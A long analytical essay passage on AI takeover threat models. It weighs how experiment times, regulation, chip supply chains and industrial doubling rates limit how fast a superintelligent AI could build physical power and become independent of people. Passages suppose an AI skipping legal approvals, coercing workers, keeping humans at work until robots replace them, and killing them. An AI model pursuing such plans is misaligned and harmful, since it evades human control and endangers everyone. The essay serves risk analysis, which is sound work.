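A purely intellectual breakthrough might get around this delay. If an AI could work out protein structures by thought alone, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon. He grants that even a superintelligence might need a long time to build advanced tools if it landed in the thirteenth century knowing no physics or chemistry. But today's world has commercial protein synthesis, cameras that capture events lasting trillionths of a second, and vast amounts of data. He therefore rejects the comparison to a fast mind trapped in a statue and returns to his civilization in a box, this time with slow Internet access. Its people would draw every inference they could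 from each piece of data, as codebreakers do.

He concludes that an AI may well spend time waiting for the physical world, but that the total wait may not seem long to people outside. He gives no figure. The civilization in the box would use a three-day wait well, but it would still have to wait three days for the proteins. AlphaFold has since provided the breakthrough he named, but it has not eliminated such waits.

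He notes in a footnote that his trust in existing data has a limit. In some simple mathematical models of learning, a learner who can ask its own questions learns at a fundamentally different rate from one who sees only answers to questions others chose. An archive of old experiments contains only answers to other people's questions.

### "Thinkism" and a reply to it

Kelly's 2008 essay on The Technium criticizes a very fast version of the protein route. In the version he quotes, the AI takes a few hours to absorb the Internet's unused computing power, a few more to solve protein folding, and two days to get its proteins by courier. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism".

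Kelly argues, for example, that an AI could not study every past experiment on nuclear fission and produce a working fusion reactor a day later. He expects fast simulations of cells to become possible, but somebody would have to check them against real cells, which live at their own pace. He does not deny that AI would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions that no person would think of.

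In a shorter version, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that problem-solving takes imagination and persistence. This weakens his case, since a good enough AI could have both. His argument about missing data, which Benthall also makes, avoids this problem.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, asks how much data a discovery requires. People in the ancient world had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and people needed most of that time to turn them into microscopes that could show cells. In such cases, people may have lacked an idea. The essay also cites a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels.

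The Napoleon example is less helpful than it looks, because the participants had seen him before and a few pixels were enough to remind them. The same pixels would not have shown what he looked like to someone who had never seen him. An AI trying to predict how a new kind of molecular machine behaves would often lack that kind of prior knowledge.

Kelly's critic also suggests ways to get through experiments sooner:

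- **Make them faster.** A smaller experiment often finishes sooner. To study falling objects, an AI could drop a diamond grain the size of a cell in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower.
- **Run many at once.** One automated system tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanoliters of each.
- **Choose better ones, and so need fewer.** A better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

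The essay cites the Second World War as evidence that the pace of innovation can change. It says people invented radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within those six years. By its guess, innovation went three or four times as fast as before. Some of this work was done before the war, when Britain already had working radar stations and Germany had flown a jet. But even a fourfold gain, from people working in much the same kinds of laboratory, suggests that physical limits did not determine the speed of innovation in the 1930s.

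### Thirty experiments in a row

Suppose a project requires 30 experiments that take three days each, and each depends on the result of the one before. A human team that needs four days to think after each result would finish in 210 days. An AI that thinks 27 times as fast would finish in 94 days, and one that thinks a million times as fast would finish in 90 days and ten seconds.

The AI can save more time only by changing the experiments.

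| Change to the plan | Rounds in sequence | Length of each round | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 days | 90 days |
| Half the experiments run alongside the others | 15 | 3 days | 45 days |
| Better choices leave only five experiments | 5 | 3 days | 15 days |
| The five experiments also run three times as fast | 5 | 1 day | 5 days |

Even when each experiment depends on the last, the AI can sometimes save time by preparing for every possible result in parallel. If an experiment has two possible outcomes, the AI can run it together with both of the experiments that might come next. Three tests then cover two steps in three days, and the whole project takes 45 days instead of 90. Ten steps with two outcomes each require 1,023 tests, so a machine that runs 1,536 tests at once could cover ten steps in one round, and the project would take nine days.

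The number of experiments this requires grows quickly. With ten possible outcomes at each step, the same machine could cover only four steps in a round, and the project would take 24 days. The method also fails when an experiment uses material that the previous one has to make, or when the AI did not anticipate the result. Such results are common in a new field and are often the most important.

Whether the AI can cut 30 experiments to five depends on how well it already understands the subject. It would have to learn about six times as much from each experiment, with fewer chances to notice a mistake. Ordinary failures also lengthen the wait. If one experiment in five fails because of something like a blocked pipette and has to be repeated, the original 30-experiment plan takes about 112 days on average.

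Most of these plans take longer than the week in Yudkowsky's story, but all of them would still allow a fast takeoff, which can last months. But if three-month animal studies replaced the three-day tests, thirty in a row would take seven and a half years, and five would take 15 months. Kelly's examples, aging and cancer, involve slow experiments like these. Chemistry done in tiny drops is much quicker, so we can learn little from his examples about how long an AI would take to develop new materials or molecular machines.

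### Sandberg's list and Amodei's five factors

Experiments are one item on a list of possible limits that Sandberg posted to a futurist email group. Loosemore and Goertzel answered each item in their 2011 article.

| Possible limit on an intelligence explosion | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working human-level AI |
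| Gathering data through experiments | More intelligence would find faster ways to experiment |
| Complexity of the software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Supply of hardware | A shortage would slow only the early stages |
| Bandwidth between AIs | Research divides into parts that need little communication |
| Delays from the speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics leave plenty of room |

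They argue that some of the wait for experiments may depend on how clever the experimenter is. An engineer who wants to study chip manufacturing may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a smarter one might get the same information from a tiny experiment. They also point out that companies complain about the cost of scientists, not the slowness of nature. It would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists and also reached the highest possible speed of experiment, so the limits on experiments must lie further ahead.

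The coincidence is less strange than Loosemore and Goertzel suggest. A company with a fixed budget hires scientists until it would gain more by buying equipment, then buys equipment until it would gain more by hiring, so both will seem scarce at the same time. This follows from Yudkowsky's point that money flows to whatever is holding up the work. If thinking suddenly cost almost nothing, the company would soon have too little equipment. They are right that faster experiments are possible, but their argument doesn't show how much faster.

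Some of their other answers also depend on this one. They say that an AI held up by complicated software could switch to faster hardware, but also that developing such hardware would require a laboratory and new experiments. They suggest that an AI a thousand times as capable as a person might produce a thousand years of science in one year, but they assume that experiments do not become a significant limit before then, and Kelly disputes that assumption.

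In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a position between these two. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, extra pilots don't help much. He proposes asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what else the task needs. He lists five things that could limit the value of intelligence: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

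He then applies this to biology, where he used to work. He imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. His main reason is that a few discoveries drive much of the field, and many of those could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize what they could do with it. CRISPR is better evidence than hot-air balloons that a missing idea can delay progress, because it comes from a modern science with well-equipped laboratories.

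Amodei is open to the idea that AIs could make 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very skeptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one. Both would require at least a hundred times the normal pace, but the one-year case leaves less time for experiments. Each experiment has a minimum duration, and researchers have to run a certain number in sequence to learn what they can't deduce. If each takes three months, there is time for four in one year and forty in ten. AIs could work on thousands of problems in parallel, but in one year they couldn't run more than four successive experiments on any of them.

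In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stop improving near the level of the best people. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but thinks the added intelligence will matter less and less as other factors limit progress. He also expects intelligence to eventually find ways around many of these limits, such as cell experiments that replace animal studies. He and the critic therefore disagree mainly about how soon a much smarter AI could find such workarounds.

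### Automated laboratories in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have now run enough real experiments to give some idea of how long an experimental cycle takes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks operates by remote control.

The task was to make protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients, robots mixed them and measured the results, and GPT-5 used those results to plan the next round. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system cut the cost per gram to 40% below that of the best earlier method, and each liter of the mixture yielded 27% more protein. R&D World reports that the system made a standard fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, after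 36,000 reactions over six months with little human help.

*GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration* reports that the laboratory ran these reactions on 580 plates in six successive rounds. Each round included about 6,000 reactions, but the laboratory averaged only one round a month. Although it could run many reactions in parallel, it completed only six steps that depended on earlier results. At that rate, 30 dependent steps would take two and a half years.

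A monthly round is probably far from the shortest possible, since this was an early project and the companies had to get a new system working. But the task was unusually suitable for automation, because the goal was a number that a machine could measure. The researchers also already knew how to make the protein, and improving a known method is much easier than inventing a molecular machine.

Other projects suggest that much of the delay comes from the work around an experiment:

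- **Google's laboratory agents.** 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes software that keeps a digital copy of the laboratory bench, including the position of the robot arm and the liquid in each container. It checks for collisions and mismatched containers before the robot moves. People still review the designs and supervise the robot.
- **Molecule.one's chemistry laboratory.** A team of AI agents picked a promising area of chemistry, planned experiments, ran them on automated equipment and analyzed the results within one month. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, reports that it would have failed without people. The company found that ordinary laboratory work is full of small human steps that nobody notices until a machine has to do them.
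- **Eve, a robot scientist.** Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that a Swedish team added language models and automated reasoning to an older robot built for drug research. The system can now form hypotheses about yeast, propose experiments and evaluate the results.

One of Google's experiments also shows why skipping steps can be risky. The AI was screening versions of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and concluded it had found a better molecule. A control experiment then showed that the molecule did not really recognize its target. The AI changed its design rules, and the next round went better. An AI that had dropped the control to save time would have based its later work on a mistake.

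Materials researchers use software to choose experiments as well as to run them. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes CAMEO, which looks for new inorganic materials by choosing tests that should reveal the most about how a material's composition affects its structure and properties. In another system, a person votes measurements up or down as they come in. That system found what the person wanted in significantly less time than manual searching. This result supports the claim that better choices can replace some experiments, though part of the judgment came from a person.

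*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of such projects, concludes that AI can complete the cycle of design, experiment and analysis within a limited setup, but that nobody has demonstrated a general AI scientist that works unattended. It cites a 2025 study in which AI models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work. It adds that automated laboratories existed before language models, and that the models still depend on the same engineering. A better model can therefore plan experiments that the available robots are unable to carry out.

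### Waiting for permission

Some delays come from bureaucracy rather than from cells or robots. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", so designing one in an hour would do little good. He expects these delays to continue until an AI is capable enough to get around the bureaucracy.

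Yudkowsky's remark blames officials for too much of the delay. Amodei notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and thinks better procedures could arguably have cut this to two. Those two months would still be needed because researchers have to vaccinate volunteers and then wait to see who falls ill. Amodei also thinks ordinary drug trials are slow largely because the drugs are weak. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life takes a huge study to evaluate, while a drug that works very well can show its effect sooner.

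An AI that does not care about the law would still have to wait for cells to grow, but it could skip applying for approval. It might not need the knowledge that a safety trial provides either, if it is building something for its own use and does not mind whom it harms. Amodei's forecast is for AI that respects such constraints, so it may overestimate the wait for an AI that doesn't. However, an unlicensed laboratory can attract the police, and a supplier can refuse an order without the right papers.

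People can also remove a legal delay whenever they choose. A government that feared a rival or a pandemic might waive its rules in a day, and an AI could encourage it to. Slow approvals therefore offer protection only as long as people want to keep them.

Slow approvals could reduce how much warning people get. Christiano expects the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, so people would see large changes before the fastest ones. Yudkowsky thinks regulation will prevent most of these early changes. An AI might be able to drive a car, for instance, but unable to get officials to allow it on the road. The economy would then look normal until an AI arrived that did not need their permission. His prediction requires regulators to hold back nearly every useful application. That is hard to believe of software, most of which needs no approval, but more plausible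 for medicine, transport and construction.

### Estimating one technology at a time

General arguments about waiting times can't settle how long an AI would take to reach the physical-capability threshold, because the answer depends on what it has to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published in July, complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It cites Ajeya Cotra's claim that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft after a year or two. Epoch AI proposes to examine such claims in three steps:

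1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AIs can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop it, or what resources they would need.

One of the three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have already forecast when AI will lead to particular technologies. Economists have estimated how AI might affect growth, but we can't infer from a growth rate when anyone will build a particular machine. Other writers point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but not that factories can. Engineers have drawn up detailed plans for future technologies, usually without asking how AI would change the schedule. The only public example Epoch AI could think of that has explicit assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's study of solar power built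 by robots.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Epoch AI replies that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and that Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide system of communication satellites about 19 years ahead of time. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that a full list of such predictions might look much worse. Both men also showed only that something was possible. The proposal requires estimating how long something will take, which is harder because a plan that breaks no law of physics can still need any number of failed prototypes.

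The last objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first estimating what a billion AIs could do if each were as good as the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs would need fifty years, a smarter group might still find a shortcut, so the method can't prove that a technology would come slowly. Epoch AI says such a result would at least show which abilities the argument depends on.

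To estimate how long Yudkowsky's protein route would take, we most need to know how many successive rounds of experiments it would take to get from today's designed proteins to a molecular factory that can copy itself. Nobody has a good estimate. If each round took three days, 30 rounds would take three months and 300 would take two and a half years. At the pace of the GPT-5 project, about a month per round, 300 rounds would take 25 years.

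## Checking whether it could keep going without the human economy

Even if the experiments succeed and the AI gains control of factories, weapons or a government, its chips still need electricity from power stations that people operate, and the chips eventually wear out. If people stop delivering fuel, spare parts or new chips, the AI could lose that control. An AI that can supply itself doesn't face this danger, so the importance of later bottlenecks depends largely on how self-sufficient the AI is.

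In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its physical equipment, such as chips, power stations and the robots that repair them. Today's AIs are nowhere near this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, agree that AIs probably still need tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

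### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) argues that futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. Modern wealth comes from specialization and trade. Goods reach us from distant places, made of parts from other distant places. Shipping is expensive, but people who specialize become so much better at their work that it is worth the expense. It seems natural to imagine self-sufficient factories and colonies in the future because living cells make most of what they need, and so did the small tribes in which people evolved.

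Hanson used "local singularity" for a small group that suddenly grows strong enough to take over everything. Such a group would need a powerful technology whose progress depended only on its own discoveries, and he wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. Chip design, for example, keeps getting harder, and it advances because a world that keeps getting richer can spend more on it.

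Hanson made a similar point about nanotechnology. Manufacturing accounted for about 15% of the economy when he wrote, but its machines and buildings accounted for only about 5%, and precise control of atoms would directly lower the cost of only those. A device that could make anything would also have to check its products, dispose of its waste and recover from its errors without human help. Hanson thought this would take far better AI than existed at the time, but this objection is weaker against the present argument, which starts by assuming such an AI.

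Hanson conceded that self-sufficiency is physically possible and asked whether people would find it worth the cost. An AI that feared its suppliers might accept a much higher cost than a company would, as a government may pay extra to make its own ammunition. To rule out a takeover on these grounds, Hanson would have to show that even an AI determined to become self-sufficient would fall too far behind the rest of the world before it succeeded.

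The AI could also avoid most of the difficulty by delaying its independence. When Hanson posted excerpts on Overcoming Bias in 2008, one reader replied that isolated groups were less of a worry than companies like Google, which take ideas from everyone else but keep many of their own private. An AI could likewise read published research and buy other people's parts until it no longer needed to.

### Yudkowsky's reply

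Yudkowsky's early view was closer to Hanson's. On the mailing list where Hanson first posted the idea, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that a sudden takeover would probably require at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory. He made an exception for a small laboratory that could already have AI do much of the design work when the first molecular factories arrived.

*Total Nano Domination* (2008), part of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, explains how a group might outgrow its need for suppliers. Engelbart's team had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility, so it couldn't improve either or make it cheaper. A group's improvements can build on each other only within the work it does for itself. Advanced molecular nanotechnology, if it is possible, would bring nearly all of that work inside the group. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, so the surroundings would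 contain an unlimited supply of perfect spare parts, and a factory that could build solar cells could power itself.

He illustrated the difference with time travel. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because nobody then could make another. They might manage it with a molecular factory and a library of advanced designs, because the factory could copy itself.

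The essay is more cautious than its title suggests, because Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology might develop gradually, with no group gaining a sudden lead. A factory might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need "one last expensive computer chip" from outside. Rival countries would then have factories that were nearly as complete, as well as their old nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky also thought Drexler was too optimistic about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a failed part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

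His argument requires a system that can design, debug and manufacture everything it needs. It is easier to believe in 2026 than it was in 2008 that AI could do the designing and debugging, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Manufacturing is as hard as ever, because without molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built, an AI would need a version of ordinary industry that runs without people.

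### What a self-sufficient base would contain

In one of the smallest proposals, a participant in a discussion of takeover scenarios suggests a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. That might be enough to start from, but it leaves out the mines, refineries and machine shops that supply a robot factory, so the AI would have to rely on stockpiles until it had built them.

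Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has worked out what a complete industrial base would have to produce. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes robots and computers replace all the workers, then calculates which mix of industries could grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made. Construction makes up nearly a fifth of that mix's output and machinery about a sixth. Most of the rest is metals, vehicles, electronics and other industrial goods. Robots and data centers together make up only about 2%.

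The robots would also have to last. Binder estimates that a humanoid robot costing $30,000 and working around the clock would produce about $260,000 of value a year, enough to pay for itself in six weeks. But a robot that broke down for good after five weeks would never pay for its replacement, and a population of such robots would shrink. Lee considers durability and hands the two main weaknesses of current humanoids. Cotra thinks the robots' control software holds them back more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs much more useful.

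Lee also stresses that the remaining human jobs are widely scattered. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the other 1%. Binder (2026) answers this kind of objection in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short.

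Binder's answer works for an economy where people cooperate. An AI trying to operate independently of people may fail if it can't do one task in twenty, because the people who do that task can stop. So an industry could be 95% automated and growing explosively while its owners could still shut it down.

In another issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring this dependence by asking how much an industry's output would fall if every person left it. In every major sector the answer has always been 100%, because machines such as tractors need people to run them. She calls the point at which machines could first produce anything on their own "adequacy". For the whole chain of industries that make and run AI, adequacy is roughly the point at which the AI could survive without humans. Cotra expects it to come after AIs have taken over AI research, because they would then learn physical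 skills from much less data.

### The chip supply chain

Chips are probably the hardest thing for the base to make. The chain starts with mines that produce very pure quartz. Refiners turn the quartz into silicon, and other companies grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into wafers. A chip factory builds circuits on each wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines that print the patterns with light. Other plants then cut up the wafers, connect the chips to memory and assemble the servers.

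A few companies control the most difficult steps in making AI chips. Google designs its own, but Cotra points out that companies that do this still depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies TSMC with the machines that print its finest patterns. An AI that seized a chip factory would still need ASML's spare parts, as well as gases and chemicals from many other firms.

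It would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of work, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects later AIs to learn well enough by trial and error to recover what the textbooks leave out. Her first reply is stronger if automation happens openly, with the staff's help, than if the AI has to take the factory by force.

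Most factories also take one to two years to build, according to Binder. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone builds a large plant, and specialized equipment can take more than a year to arrive. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut construction to three to six months. A chip factory is harder to build than most because it needs extremely clean rooms and a lot of specialized equipment. The energy part of Binder's series estimates that the semiconductor industry takes 235 days to put as much electricity into its products as went into its plants, while the aluminum industry takes 38 days.

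An independent AI might not need to copy this chain exactly. People have optimized it to make chips cheaply, and an AI that cared more about independence could choose simpler methods. Electron-beam machines, for example, draw circuits directly onto the wafer. They are very slow, but they can make fine patterns and are much easier to build than ASML's best machines. One defender of the fast scenario suggests filling enormous warehouses with them. The AI would need millions of these machines, so it would first need a large industry to build and power them.

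### How fast the base could double

Once such a base existed, its growth rate would depend on how long it took to build a second one. Estimates vary from hours to years, mostly because they measure different things.

| What doubles | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and factories (Forethought) | Today's machines, plentiful AI labor | About 1 year |
| A whole automated economy (Binder) | US production methods of 2017 | 9 to 14 months |
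| A whole automated economy (Binder) | Methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |
| The electricity supply alone (Binder) | New short-lived solar panels | 10 days to 1 month |
| Rats | Good conditions | 6 weeks |
| Fruit flies | Good conditions | Days |
| The fastest algae | Good conditions | About 2 hours |

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates the doubling time in two ways. Each year, American factories produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so they could double in about two years if all those goods were new buildings and machines. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. This method counts cars and canned food as if they were factory equipment. The second method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories raises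 the doubling time to about a year. These figures are rough, and one appendix gives "a few years" for the first doublings.

Binder's calculation avoids that mistake because it tracks which goods each industry needs. Construction delays also slow growth less than one might expect. An average wait of two years between committing materials to a building and using it would raise the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. A later part of the series finds that shorter-lived equipment and other changes suited to robots could bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months.

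All of these results describe a complete industry that is copying itself. They don't cover how long the AI would take to complete that industry the first time. An industrial base that can't make chips, for example, can't double without outside supplies, however quickly it makes steel. Input-output tables can hide this problem because their entries are in dollars, and a part that accounts for a thousandth of the cost can still stop production if only one company makes it.

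### Solar power that doubles in weeks

The fastest industrial figure in the table comes from Binder's design for a solar power system. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce as much energy as went into making them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. An industry that doubles every few weeks could use much flimsier panels.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter and needs to last only a year. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminum lines carry it 1,000 kilometers. Making enough of the system to deliver one watt takes about 900,000 joules. A watt is one joule per second, so it delivers that much energy in about 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days.

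If energy were the only constraint, the system could double in about seven days. Counting the energy that goes into the factories raises this to 13 days, and counting the time to build them and process materials raises it to 16. Even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain, the different versions of the design double in about a month or less.

The design assumes unlimited robot labor and some unproven parts. Nobody makes this type of solar cell on a large scale, and the battery's catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Binder warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels and may limit growth more. If power doubled every 16 days and chips every year, then after a year the AI would have about seven million times as much electricity but only twice as many chips. The study shows that energy need not limit growth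 to one doubling a year, but not how fast everything else could grow.

### Comparisons with living things

Algae can copy themselves in hours from sunlight, air, water and a few minerals, so self-copying at that speed is possible. But algae can't make steel or carry electricity across a continent, as Binder notes, so they couldn't run an industrial economy. Forethought therefore also looks at animals with brains, which can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways. However, animal growth rates are weak evidence about machines, as Epoch AI warns.

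The animals are also far from self-sufficient. Fruit fly populations can double in days because the flies eat fruit, which plants took months to grow. Rats living on a farmer's grain have the same advantage. A robot factory that bought finished motors and chips could also double quickly, but it would stop when the deliveries stopped.

### Ten doublings to match the world

Suppose an AI controls a complete industrial base one-thousandth the size of world industry, and the rest of world industry doesn't grow. Ten doublings would multiply the AI's base by 1,024, making it about as large as the rest.

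| Doubling time | Time to match world industry |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 year at first, halving after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| 1 year at first, halving after every doubling | 2 years |
| 1 month | 10 months |
| 16 days | 5 months |

The two middle rows use Forethought's guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled, as manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. Forethought based this guess on data from other industries because reliable data on robots don't exist.

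Hanson's objection affects this calculation if the rest of the world is growing too. If world industry doubled every two years while the base doubled every year, the base would need twenty years to catch up instead of ten, because it would double relative to world industry only once every two years. If both doubled every year, the base would never catch up. The AI would need to grow much faster than everyone else, including people using AI and robots of their own.

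The starting size matters too. A thousandth of world industry is already large and would include thousands of robots as well as mines, power plants and chip factories. Growing from a millionth to the size of world industry would take twenty doublings, or twenty years at one a year. The early doublings might also be slow. Binder estimates that if human-level AI arrived today, the economy's overall production would take several years to double, because it has few robots and too few of the machines that make them. Electricity output alone would take about four years to double, since the power industry is already large and expanding it requires a lot of capital.

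At one doubling a year, the base would be about 3% of world industry after five years and would need five more to match it. It would be very hard to hide during those last five years. At one doubling a month, people would have only five months to respond between the base reaching 3% and matching world industry. But an AI could survive with a much smaller base if that base made everything it needed and people couldn't destroy it.

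### Living on existing hardware

An AI wouldn't need new chips at first. The world's stock at the end of 2025, about 15.7 million H100s, could hold roughly 1.7 million copies of a model the size of DeepSeek v3, and the chips would keep working for some time after the last chip factory closed.

In an online argument, one defender of the fast scenario imagined that everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one brilliant AI on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last thirty years, and according to the defender, chips can last decades if kept cool and clean. A critic answered that without staff, the electricity grid would fail within days and most generators within weeks.

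Both could be right, because the two cases differ so much in size. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a square meter of solar panel in a sunny place averages about 40. A nine-chip copy of DeepSeek v3 would need batteries and around 160 square meters of panels, which a few robots might collect from nearby roofs. A data center with 300,000 chips would need more than five square kilometers. So if the grid failed, a few copies of the AI might keep running, but the AI as a whole would lose nearly all of its thinking power.

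The surviving AIs would then have to restart chip production before their hardware ran out. Half the chips would be left after about 13 years if 5% failed each year, or after about three years if 20% did. More efficient software could make up for some of the losses by fitting more copies on each chip. The defender granted that rebuilding the chip industry would take a long while, but thought the AI would have all the time it needed. That is only true if no people are left to interfere, because they could use those years to hunt down a few weak AIs.

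### Keeping people at work

An AI could pay people to keep running power stations and chip factories much as they do now, instead of replacing them. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be better at their jobs, firms would be better run and more people would move into manual work. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, described converting car factories to make robots, with AIs coaching unskilled workers through their phones.

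Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would still need. Cotra suggests that an AI civilization with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are spread across the whole economy. The number matters because an AI might guard or threaten a thousand people in one place, but it could hardly watch ten million people spread across every country as closely. Those ten million would also need farms, hospitals and schools, so the AI would have to keep most of the human economy running.

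Threats also work better for jobs that are easy to check, such as carrying boxes. A frightened engineer in a chip factory could enter slightly wrong settings and ruin months of production before anyone knew why. An AI that understood the process well enough to catch this could nearly do without the engineer.

Attacking human society would be even riskier for an AI that still relied on it. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make its chips would destroy the system it depends on, and that it couldn't be confident of replacing them without first testing that it could do all their jobs. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation similarly lists the ability to survive without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

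This gives a careful AI a reason to wait, but not to give up. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could keep people alive and working for decades while it built robots to replace them. Cotra likewise thinks AIs might take over the world and hold it while they still depended on people for important physical work. A reckless AI, or one that overestimated its abilities, might attack before it was ready, killing people before it ran out of power or chips.

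## Deciding which later difficulties are moot

An AI that still needs people's power stations and chip factories could gain control and then lose it. That is awkward for defenders of the mootness reply, whose full argument runs as follows:

1. The AI crosses the physical-capability threshold at time *T*.
2. Difficulty *D* has no effect until after *T*.
3. Nothing that happens after *T* changes the outcome.
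4. So *D* does not change the outcome.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But "nothing that happens after *T*" includes *D* itself, so a defender needs a reason to think the outcome would survive *D*. Whether *D* matters also depends on what "the outcome" means. If an AI kills everyone and its chips then wear out, the shortage of chips makes no difference to humanity, but it determines whether the AI survives.

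Defenders also have to use the same threshold to dismiss a difficulty and to show that the outcome is final, which creates a trade-off. If they set it early, for example when an AI is first able to seize a government, few difficulties come before it, but people might still take the government back. If they set it late, when the AI has its own mines, robots and chip factories and can defend them, its position would be hard to reverse, but most of the slow work of building would come before the threshold.

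### Limits, advantages and points of no return

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky accepts that physics restricts what a given computer can do and how much hardware anyone can assemble in a given time, but he writes that these limits don't affect his basic prediction if they are very high compared with human brains. This is a good answer to the objection that growth can't go on forever, because an AI that stops at a million times human ability will already have surpassed every human. It doesn't address delays that occur while the AI is still near the human level.

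Loosemore and Goertzel make a similar point about a smaller rise, to between 100 and 1,000 times human ability. They write that an AI scientist at the top of that range could start the day with high-school physics and invent relativity by the end of it. If the limits on experiments lie beyond this range, as they think, those limits would come too late to prevent an explosion. Even if they are right, they have shown only that ability would rise steeply, not that people would then lose control.

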